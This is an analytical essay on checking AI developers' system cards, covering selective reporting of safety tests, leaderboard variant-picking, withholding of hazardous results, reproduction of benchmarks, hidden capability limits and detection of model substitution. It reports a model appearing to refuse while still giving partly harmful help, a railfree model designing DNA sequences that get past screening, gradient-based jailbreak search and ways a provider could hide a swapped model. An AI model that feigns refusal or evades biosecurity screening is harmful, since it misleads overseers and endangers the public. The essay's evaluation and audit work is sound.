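According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian AI Safety Institute uses "selective disclosure" in a different sense, to mean evaluators rightly withholding hazardous datasets or methods for breaking safeguards.

### Three published passes

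Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model passes any given safety test with probability 0.9, an unsafe model passes with probability 0.5, and the tests are independent. A reader starts by thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer runs three tests and reports three passes.

Probability of this report if the model is safe: 0.9³ = 0.729

Probability if it is unsafe: 0.5³ = 0.125

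Belief that it is safe: 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85

Now suppose the developer runs ten tests and publishes three passes without mentioning the other seven tests. The reader sees the same report, but the developer will produce it whenever the model passes at least three of the ten tests.

Probability of this report if the model is safe: 1 − (0.1¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9 × 0.1⁹ + 45 × 0.9² × 0.1⁸) = 0.9999996

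Probability if it is unsafe: 1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.945

Belief that it is safe: 0.9999996 / (0.9999996 + 0.945) = 0.51

If the developer ran ten tests and published only three passes, those passes are almost worthless as evidence, because an unsafe model would pass at least three of the ten about 95 percent of the time. A reader who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can only arrive at an estimate between the one for three tests and the one for ten. If three and ten seem equally likely, the probability that the model is safe is about 62 percent.

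A complete list of tests, fixed before the developer runs any of them, would solve this problem if the developer then published every result. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Starting from even odds, a reader with all ten results would arrive at these beliefs:

| Passes out of ten | Belief that the model is safe |
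|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% |
| 9 | 97.5% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 3 | less than 0.01% |

A developer could have published the same three passes in any of these cases.

The developer has to list the tests before it sees the results, because otherwise it can leave out the failures. The list doesn't have to include every test. If the developer names three tests in advance and reports all three, three passes again give 85 percent, even if it ran seven others without reporting them, because the results didn't affect which tests it chose to report. The developer would also have to fix the settings and the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, it could run one test ten times and report only the best run.

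Real safety tests are rarely independent, and nobody knows the true pass rates of safe and unsafe models, so the exact percentages don't apply to any actual card. Readers of a real card still need to know which results the developer had to choose from.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Researchers have measured this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by having visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model there, and that the site would publish a score only for the variant they released. From January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the site's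 separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Every score includes some luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high, even if the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where most of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

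The researchers also simulated larger gains, but their figures conflict. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while in the main text they report about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the researchers had picked the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test them if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. For companies that test more than ten models in parallel, it promised to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

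Arena has a good case against the simulation, and new votes do remove the effect of luck. But its point about overlapping margins supports its critics. The 17-point gap between identical models is luck, and a company benefits from luck when it keeps the best of many scores. The margins in that experiment were about 22 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals and the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average until new votes arrived. Arena's lower figure doesn't contradict this, because margins narrow as votes accumulate.

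Outsiders cannot work out how much Meta gained, because Arena publishes scores only for released models and Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores. The blogger Simon Willison criticised Arena's first public reply for not addressing the unpublished scores, which he argued would help people judge how good these companies are at building models. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. They acknowledge that they have a stake in this, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

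Selecting results by score could mislead readers of a system card for longer than readers of a leaderboard, because new votes can correct a leaderboard score. A developer that chooses the snapshot or test setting with the highest score may publish that score in its system card only once.

### Why readers can't simply assume the worst

Two economists argued in 1981 that a seller gains nothing by withholding information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, by one of them (Grossman, 1981), uses the example of a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says there are at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the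 buyer concludes that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the full number, even if he has no competitors.

Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal each one but not misstate it. He can always reveal everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. This means no report leaves the buyer's opinion too low. Because a rational buyer's opinions must be correct on average, no report can leave them too high either, so the buyer can infer everything that matters to the purchase from any report the salesman chooses.

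If this argument held for system cards, readers would assume that each missing result was bad, and developers would publish nearly everything to avoid that assumption. But system cards only partly meet the argument's four premises.

First, readers must know that the developer has a result, as Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. This is plausible for a well-known public benchmark on which every rival reports a score, and a reader should be suspicious if one developer leaves it out. But readers can't know this about internal tests they have never heard of. They can also rarely find a missing score elsewhere. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection had results from only one party.

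A result may also be missing because the developer never ran the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all models would fail a certain test, that developers run it on 60 percent of models regardless of quality, and that they publish only passes. Out of 100 models, readers will see no result for the 50 that would fail and the 20 that would pass but were not tested. When a result is missing, readers should therefore put the chance of failure at 50 in 70, or 71 percent. The missing result is still evidence that the model would fail, but it is much weaker evidence than the missing label on the box of apples.

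Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested treating the number of facts the seller knows as something the buyer can't check, but he didn't explore that case. Readers of system cards are in that buyer's position, because they can't check how many facts the developer knows.

The second premise is that the seller loses almost nothing by disclosing. Adding a score to a card that already runs to hundreds of pages takes little effort. But publishing a method for extracting dangerous information from a model could be very damaging, and a developer might hold it back even if the rest of its results were excellent. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and showed that the salesman will then report the most favourable ones. The buyer can allow for this because he knows how many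 facts there are in total. Someone who reads only the summary of a card can turn to the detailed results, but those may also be a selection.

Third, buyers must be able to check what the seller says. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. A score on a public benchmark resembles the diamond's weight, but a reader needs access to the model and the right settings to check it. A claim that a model is "better aligned" is closer to the promise of happiness. Grossman argued that where quality is too hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty against something visible, such as a car breaking down, but system cards come with no such warranty.

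The last premise is that readers assume withheld results are bad. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another, who then guessed what it was. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because most withheld results never become public.

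In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose AI systems to help them with decisions from a pool that included some poor ones. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score. Participants who saw only the accuracy scores chose much better than those who saw neither, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But the experimenters decided which score to hide, and hid the same one for every system. A developer writing a system card can look at the results before deciding what to hide, so the card's incomplete information may be far less helpful. Erlei and colleagues also warn that companies can selectively curate model cards and benchmark results.

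### The case for withholding

Biology offers the clearest reasons for secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, set out what its members thought they should publish from biological safety tests in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum worries about information that would help someone cause harm, and about drawing attention to forms of misuse that people might not otherwise have considered. It proposes three tiers:

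| Tier | Who gets the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full accounts of the threat, detailed methods and interpretation, and ways of enhancing the model for testing |
| 3 | Those who need it to guard against the risk, such as the developer and national security bodies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

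Reports in the first tier, which is public, should give the model's accuracy on benchmarks, human scores where people took part, and the general level of risk. They should also include one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. Reed and colleagues scored reports that three developers published in spring 2025, and none included a sample question. The industry's own case for secrecy doesn't explain that omission, since it allows such questions to be published.

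The Forum lets the tier depend on the result for eight of its 18 kinds of information. If a model turns out to have crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but readers may get plenty of detail on reassuring results and hardly any on alarming ones, as they would from a developer that only wanted to look good. Publishing the risk level at least lets readers learn that the model crossed the threshold. However, the Forum allows even a general finding to stay private if it would confirm a specific new threat.

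The Forum reports, but does not adopt, the view of some experts that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These experts reason that publishing such a result reveals less and that outsiders need the details to judge the claim. Readers also have reason to want the details because developers rely on such claims to justify releasing a model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) argues against releasing the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Attackers could reuse the prompts, and developers could train on them, after which a good score would no longer show that the model resists attacks in general. The paper recommends publishing overall results and giving the affected companies and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details.

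Trade secrets are a legitimate reason to withhold information, but a weaker one from the reader's point of view, since protecting them helps the company and does nothing for public safety. The Forum cites proprietary concerns as a reason to keep training data private and to limit access to custom-built benchmarks. A competitor could learn a lot from OpenAI's internal coding tasks, for example, but much less from the number of tests the company ran.

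### Telling justified from convenient omission

A reader can compare the reason for secrecy with what is missing. The danger of a virology question may justify withholding the question, but it rarely justifies withholding the number of questions. OpenAI left out the number of items in Astra's internal hallucination test, and neither public safety nor trade secrecy is an obvious reason for the omission. OpenAI could also publish the error rates of the monitor it used to compare Astra and Sol without exposing any code. Readers lack this information whether OpenAI omitted it through carelessness or because omitting it was convenient.

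An omission is less worrying if the developer announces it than if readers have to discover it. When OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from the Astra card, for example, its explanation at least gave readers something to check. A general rule about what to withhold is more convincing still if the developer published it before testing and applies it to good results as well as bad ones. An omission is more suspicious if the developer stops reporting a test just after its scores get worse, or if rivals publish the same information without apparent harm.

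Readers can sometimes judge later whether a developer had good reason to withhold information. The Forum suggests that developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. If a developer does this regularly, readers can compare what it withheld with the reasons it gave at the time. Those reasons deserve less trust if the developer never publishes what it withheld.

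It also matters who decides what to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside reviews conducted within AI companies, suggests that developers could request redactions while the evaluators keep editorial control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that none commits to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. This doesn't show that any of them has suppressed a report, but when a card quotes a favourable outside finding, the developer's policy doesn't assure readers that unfavourable ones would have appeared too.

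None of these methods works if the reader doesn't know that anything is missing. A developer that ran three tests and one that ran ten can publish identical cards. The methods also fail when a developer can't show why it withheld results without revealing what it needs to keep secret. Suppose one developer finds a dangerous vulnerability, and another finds that its main safety test was badly designed. Both write that they have withheld some results for security reasons. The first can't prove this without revealing the vulnerability, and the second doesn't want to explain. A reader who has only the two cards must rely on a prior opinion of each company to judge which one had a security reason.

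## Reproducing published results through public access

A customer with access to a model can run tests the developer didn't choose and try to rerun the ones it did. But rerunning a test takes more than access and a list of questions, and customers often lack part of what the developer used.

### What a rerun requires

In the June 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people do not. To repeat that test, an outsider needs the questions, the grader, the same snapshot of the model, the prompts and tools used with it, and enough money for computing.

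The GPQA questions are public, but some other benchmark makers keep theirs private to keep them out of training data. For example, Surge AI does not release the 25 research-level mathematics problems in RiemannBench, so only the company and those it trusts can repeat the test. Developers also sometimes alter a public set. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, because even the original programs scored below 0.9 on the hidden checks. An outsider who ran all 200 would get a different score for the same model.

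Prompts and tools matter most when the model has to act as well as answer. Anthropic switched to a different harness for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because the old one caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at one setting. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the new harness and got 81 percent. Anthropic ran the same configuration and got 83 percent. The difference is fewer than two tasks, which suggests roughly how closely two competent teams can expect to agree. Customers can copy a public harness if the developer states its settings, but not an internal one, such as Anthropic's for the version of SWE-bench (a coding benchmark) that includes images.

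Reproducing a published result can be expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, spent about $2,200 to run Fable 5 once through Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long engineering projects, allows 20 hours for each of its 17 tasks, so five attempts at each could take 1,700 hours. Some results can't be reproduced through public access at any price. Anthropic marks certain scores as "not reproducible via the public API" (the interface through which customers' programs reach the model), which confirms part of Simula's finding on reproducibility. Some questions on Humanity's Last Exam without tools took longer than the one hour the interface allows, and the problems in the largest version of GraphWalks, a test of reading very long inputs, exceed its length limit.

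GPQA can be graded with an answer key, but a test with open-ended answers needs a judge, which is now usually another model. For DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 because the original judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. The benchmark's creators had found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing how systems rank. Anthropic also graded mathematical proofs with a panel of three models, one of which was Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the general public.

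Customers trying to reproduce a result most often lack access to the snapshot that was tested. The 94.1 percent result is for Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic ran several of its biological tests on an earlier snapshot, trained to be helpful without the usual training against harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. Anthropic says it did not directly compare that snapshot's performance with the final model's but expects the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. No customer can repeat those tests, and Anthropic itself relies on judgement when it applies their results to the final model.

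### Testing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Classifiers made it harder to check Mythos 5's scores using Fable 5, the version on general sale, even though the two had the same weights. Anthropic used these programs to screen requests to Fable 5 for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a prompt in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user. Through the programming interface, the customer got a refusal, or an answer from Opus 4.8 if they had opted into that fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

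Outside readers had little time to reproduce the results in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after release, according to Bike4Mind's archive page for the card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Artificial Analysis, which had supported Anthropic by evaluating Fable 5 before release, also triggered the classifiers in its tests. About 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark contains far more hard science than ordinary use does.

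On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 53 percent for Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the 9 percent of questions that triggered the safeguards. Anthropic reports 59 percent for Mythos 5 without tools. Some difference between the two set-ups other than the safeguards probably accounts for a good part of this six-point gap, because Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 lower than Anthropic did, and the new safeguards don't apply to that model. Artificial Analysis placed Opus 4.8 more than seven points behind Fable 5, so below 46 percent, whereas Anthropic reports 49.8 percent.

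The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified ARC-AGI tests on Fable 5. It keeps some of its questions private because a benchmark loses its value if the questions leak, but it has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model there. According to the foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, it therefore requires every company whose models it tests to agree to keep no data. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days, which a developer can use to look for misuse. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

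The obstacle was temporary. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new safeguards for business customers that Anthropic said could give protections equivalent to storing no data. The ARC Prize Foundation lists scores for a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, dated 9 November 2026.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models on professional and academic tasks, produced the pair of numbers that best shows the difficulty. It ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and got 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond. When it counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent, and the model's rank fell from second to 94th. The questions were the public ones, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) states that it ran the model at maximum effort, as Anthropic did. If both scores come from the same run, the questions divide as follows:

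| What happened | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered correctly | 55.6% |
| Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly | 37.6% |
| The model that answered got it wrong | 6.8% |

The higher score is within Vals AI's margin of error of Anthropic's 94.1 percent, but it does not reproduce that result because it describes a mixture of two models, with Opus 4.8 supplying at least 37.6 percent of the answers. The lower score measures how often Fable 5 both answered and was right. The classifiers blocked so many questions that this score would have been low even if the underlying model knew every answer.

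Scoring only the questions Fable 5 answered doesn't solve the problem. Its accuracy on them was 89 percent (55.6 / 62.4) if it made all the mistakes in the last row, and 100 percent if Opus 4.8 made them all. These questions also aren't a fair sample, because the classifiers removed certain subjects and left others almost untouched. Vals AI's results are compatible with the underlying model scoring anywhere from 55.6 to 100 percent on the full set, so they neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's 94.1 percent.

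Outsiders were more successful at reproducing claims about Fable 5 itself. Anthropic reports 95 percent for it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and Vals AI measured the same figure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports 84.3 percent for Fable 5, including the trials in which Opus 4.8 took over, and Vals AI measured 80.52 percent. Anthropic ran that test at high effort and Vals AI at maximum effort, and their tools or machines may also have differed. Readers would need to rule out such differences before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

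The same problem arose with Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.02 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two older models as fallbacks, and 79.03 percent if the 23 of 267 tasks that the fallbacks assisted with count as failures. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, reports in *When it answers Fable 5.1 is strong* that on some of its tests most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A fallback model that takes over at that point inherits half-finished work, so it is unclear which model's performance the final score measures. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a tester who repeats the run a month later may get a different mix of work from the models.

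### The limit that users could not see

Evaluators could count the refusals and switches in biology and cybersecurity, but not the effects of the hidden safeguards that Anthropic first applied to requests about building frontier AI models. Willison (2026) and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, both quote a passage from the original card in which Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The safeguards would instead make the answers less effective through methods such as altering the prompt or using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal signals while it runs.

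Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Criticism began within hours of the release, and Anthropic soon reversed the policy. It apologised and told Fortune in a statement that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

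Anthropic confirms the method in the revised card's section on model welfare (whether the model might itself have interests that matter), where it describes the original safeguards as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers can't learn from that section or the changelog that the limit was invisible to users. Anthropic does concede that the limit was invisible in a statement to WIRED, which says the company is changing the safeguards "to make them visible". Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

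The safeguard affected only three requests in 10,000 across all users, but a researcher measuring how well Fable 5 could design training infrastructure would have sent almost nothing except requests of the affected kind. The researcher could not have told from a weak answer alone whether the model or the safeguard was responsible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' worry at the time that the secrecy would prevent academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest.

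To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the limit itself in the system card on the day of release, and readers found it there. It said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, and a limit that gives no signal is presumably harder to work around. But the disclosure was one paragraph in 319 pages, and a researcher who missed it could have published a wrong result in good faith.

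### How closely outside runs match developers' scores

Developers' published scores have held up well where outsiders can run the same test on the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with results from its own runs. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025.

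| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 |

No pair of scores differs by as much as three points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. (Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed.) Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also checked whether developers had inflated scores by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer, and found no sign of this.

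The comparison is better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four points in some cases, and six in others, without failing the test. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores reported higher ones than Epoch AI measured, and across all seven the reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Chance could easily produce that difference, but so could routinely choosing slightly favourable settings. Epoch AI cautions that results for one model per developer on one benchmark may not be representative.

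Epoch AI's result is evidence that these developers can run a standard test competently and don't routinely invent scores. It is much weaker evidence about the design of their internal safety tests, and it doesn't show that the results of those tests are equally accurate. Any developer that publishes a GPQA score knows that others will rerun the test within days, so an accurate score is little evidence of how carefully it reports numbers nobody can check. The tests also go wrong in different ways. GPQA has an answer key, whereas OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks depended on an automated monitor whose error rates readers don't have. A developer can run such a test as described and report the result faithfully, yet still mislead readers because the monitor misses what matters.

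GPQA may not provide this reassurance for future models, because Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated (scores are too close to the maximum to separate models) and plans to stop reporting it. Outsiders are less likely to rerun many of the harder tests in Anthropic's card, because these involve private questions, model judges or many hours of computing.

### Detecting a different model behind the same name

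All of this assumes that customers know which model they are talking to. A company that serves a model could quietly replace it with a cheaper one or a compressed copy, and the customer would have only the text output to judge by. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and describes several ways a dishonest provider could hide it, such as mixing answers from the two models at random, or recognising benchmark questions and sending only those to the original model.

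Most work on detection concerns models whose weights are public, because the auditor can then run a genuine copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each of the provider's answers with answers the auditor's copy gives to the same prompt. Suppose the auditor generates 99 answers, adds the provider's, and ranks all 100 by a score computed from the text. If the provider runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. Over many prompts, too many answers near the top or bottom reveal a difference. The method needs only one request per prompt and works with ordinary questions, which makes the audit harder for the provider to spot. The paper reports tests on compressed models, further-trained models, models with altered safety behaviour and complete replacements.

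Partial substitution is harder to find. Suppose the provider sends a fraction ρ of requests to a substitute whose average score differs from the genuine model's by *D*. The average over all the answers then shifts by

ρ × *D*.

The random error in an average over *n* answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the number of answers the auditor needs grows in proportion to 1/ρ², where ρ is the fraction of requests replaced. If 50 answers were enough to detect a complete replacement, an auditor using averages would need about 5,000 to detect a replacement of one request in ten.

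Honest providers may also use different default instructions or a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness), which changes the text even when the model is the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by adjusting for temperature and examining the most surprising answers. The rationale is that an honest choice of settings shifts the whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute model used only part of the time affects only some of them. The paper tested the method on 143,955 responses from 26 honest services running one of two public models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and from seven services running substitutes. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on the auditor's own processor, so cost is not the barrier for models of this kind.

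Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT models, so they have no reference copy to compare with the model on sale. They can save its answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts later. A clear shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but the cause could be a new snapshot, a new default instruction or a retuned safeguard. Stable answers wouldn't show that the model on sale was the snapshot the developer tested for the card, because outsiders have no answers from that snapshot. Cryptographic proof of which model ran could show whether it was the tested snapshot, but only with the developer's cooperation.

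The first version of Fable 5's limit on AI development would have been hard to detect with any of these methods. It involved no second model to identify, and it did not affect ordinary requests. An auditor would have had to send the right kind of request and compare the answers with those of the unrestricted model, which Anthropic offered only to its vetted partners.

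## What deeper access gives evaluators and researchers

Anthropic created many of the obstacles that customers met when they tested Fable 5, such as the classifiers that blocked science questions. An evaluator with better access doesn't face them. With Mythos 5 and the settings Anthropic used, it could rerun GPQA Diamond and check whether the model scores 94.1 percent. But there are several kinds of access, and one that lets an evaluator check a score may be useless for checking a claim about how Anthropic chose its tests.

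### Inside the model and around it

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to the model and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text), the gradients (which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output), and the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further.
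- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results and help from its staff.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds. An evaluator with Astra's weights could not learn from them how many safety tests OpenAI had run on the model. OpenAI's complete test records would include that number, but the evaluator would still need the model to find out what the tests had missed.

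Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any computation on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison, it permits every technique that white-box access does except copying the weights. This answers the most serious security objection, that an evaluator could leak the weights or have them stolen.

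Even black-box access can include much more than a customer gets. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term to cover snapshots from different points in training, a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse, the model's raw chain of thought, and the ability to turn filters on and off. Researchers also disagree about where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and require control over the training objective for white-box. If a system card says only that an evaluator had "grey-box access", the reader can't tell whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model.

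### Which claims become checkable

Black-box access before release is enough to check most claims about what a model can do, provided the evaluator can also turn the safeguards off. For the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from June 2026, OpenAI disabled its biological filters and also supplied a "railfree" version of the model, which had no learned tendency to refuse. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused, while the railfree version set a new record, though SecureBio adds that the method it found would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. An evaluator with only the launch version would have recorded the refusal without learning whether the model could do the task.

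SecureBio tested the safeguards separately, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of harmless ones. The best models SecureBio has tested refuse more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio needed a different configuration to check each of three claims: that the model has an ability, that it declines to use it, and that the product stops users from getting at it.

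Tests run with the safeguards off don't directly show how a model will behave with them on. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, refused harmful prompts less often than GPT-5.4 had. But SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with the filters on and GPT-5.5 with them off, so it drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave in use.

Access to full transcripts also lets an evaluator check what a developer's "refusal rate" measures. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23 percent of the attempts at a DNA-screening task, but SecureBio found that it typically gave a partially correct answer anyway. On another set of tasks, the model declined, offered a safer alternative, and then included information that helped with the original request. A grader that looked only for a stated refusal would have scored those answers as safe.

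Black-box tests provide much weaker support for a claim that a model lacks an ability or never behaves in some way. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). An evaluator with grey-box access can calculate the one-in-10,000 chance by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. This works only for an answer the evaluator already has in mind. If the model reasons before answering, the probability also depends on the reasoning, so the evaluator must still average over many samples of reasoning.

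White-box access helps evaluators find problems nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it tests the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) from previous testing periods and has run new rounds of automated attacks. An outsider with black-box access can try more prompts, but largely by trial and error. White-box access provides gradients, which a program can use to calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, repeating this until it succeeds or stops making progress. If that search fails, it is better evidence that the model resists jailbreaks than failed attempts by a hundred people. Fine-tuning can similarly test claims that a model is unable to do a task. A model that still can't do the task after further training on that kind of work probably lacks the ability, while one that quickly improves may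 have had it all along.

A developer could object that some white-box attacks reveal dangers no customer could reach, since customers can't alter a model's activations or retrain it without supervision. This objection is fair if the card's claim is about the product, but not if the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a thief with the weights could do everything the evaluator did. In 2021, Google objected more broadly to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about source code, because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the trained model does, but the argument doesn't apply to weights and gradients.

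The evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues, who favour expanding access, acknowledged in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed models. So nobody has tested the reasonable expectation that it would give the most accurate picture of a model like Astra.

### What only the records can settle

Access to the model, however deep, cannot solve the problem of selective disclosure. Only the developer's records show how many tests it ran, which test questions leaked into the training data, and what results would have stopped a release.

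Developers have sometimes offered evaluators a statement instead of the records. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave an attestation to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, that METR's findings on GPT-5 didn't contradict the company's internal results. An attestation is better than silence, because OpenAI would have to lie outright to hide a contradiction. But a reader who doesn't trust OpenAI's system card has no more reason to trust its attestation.

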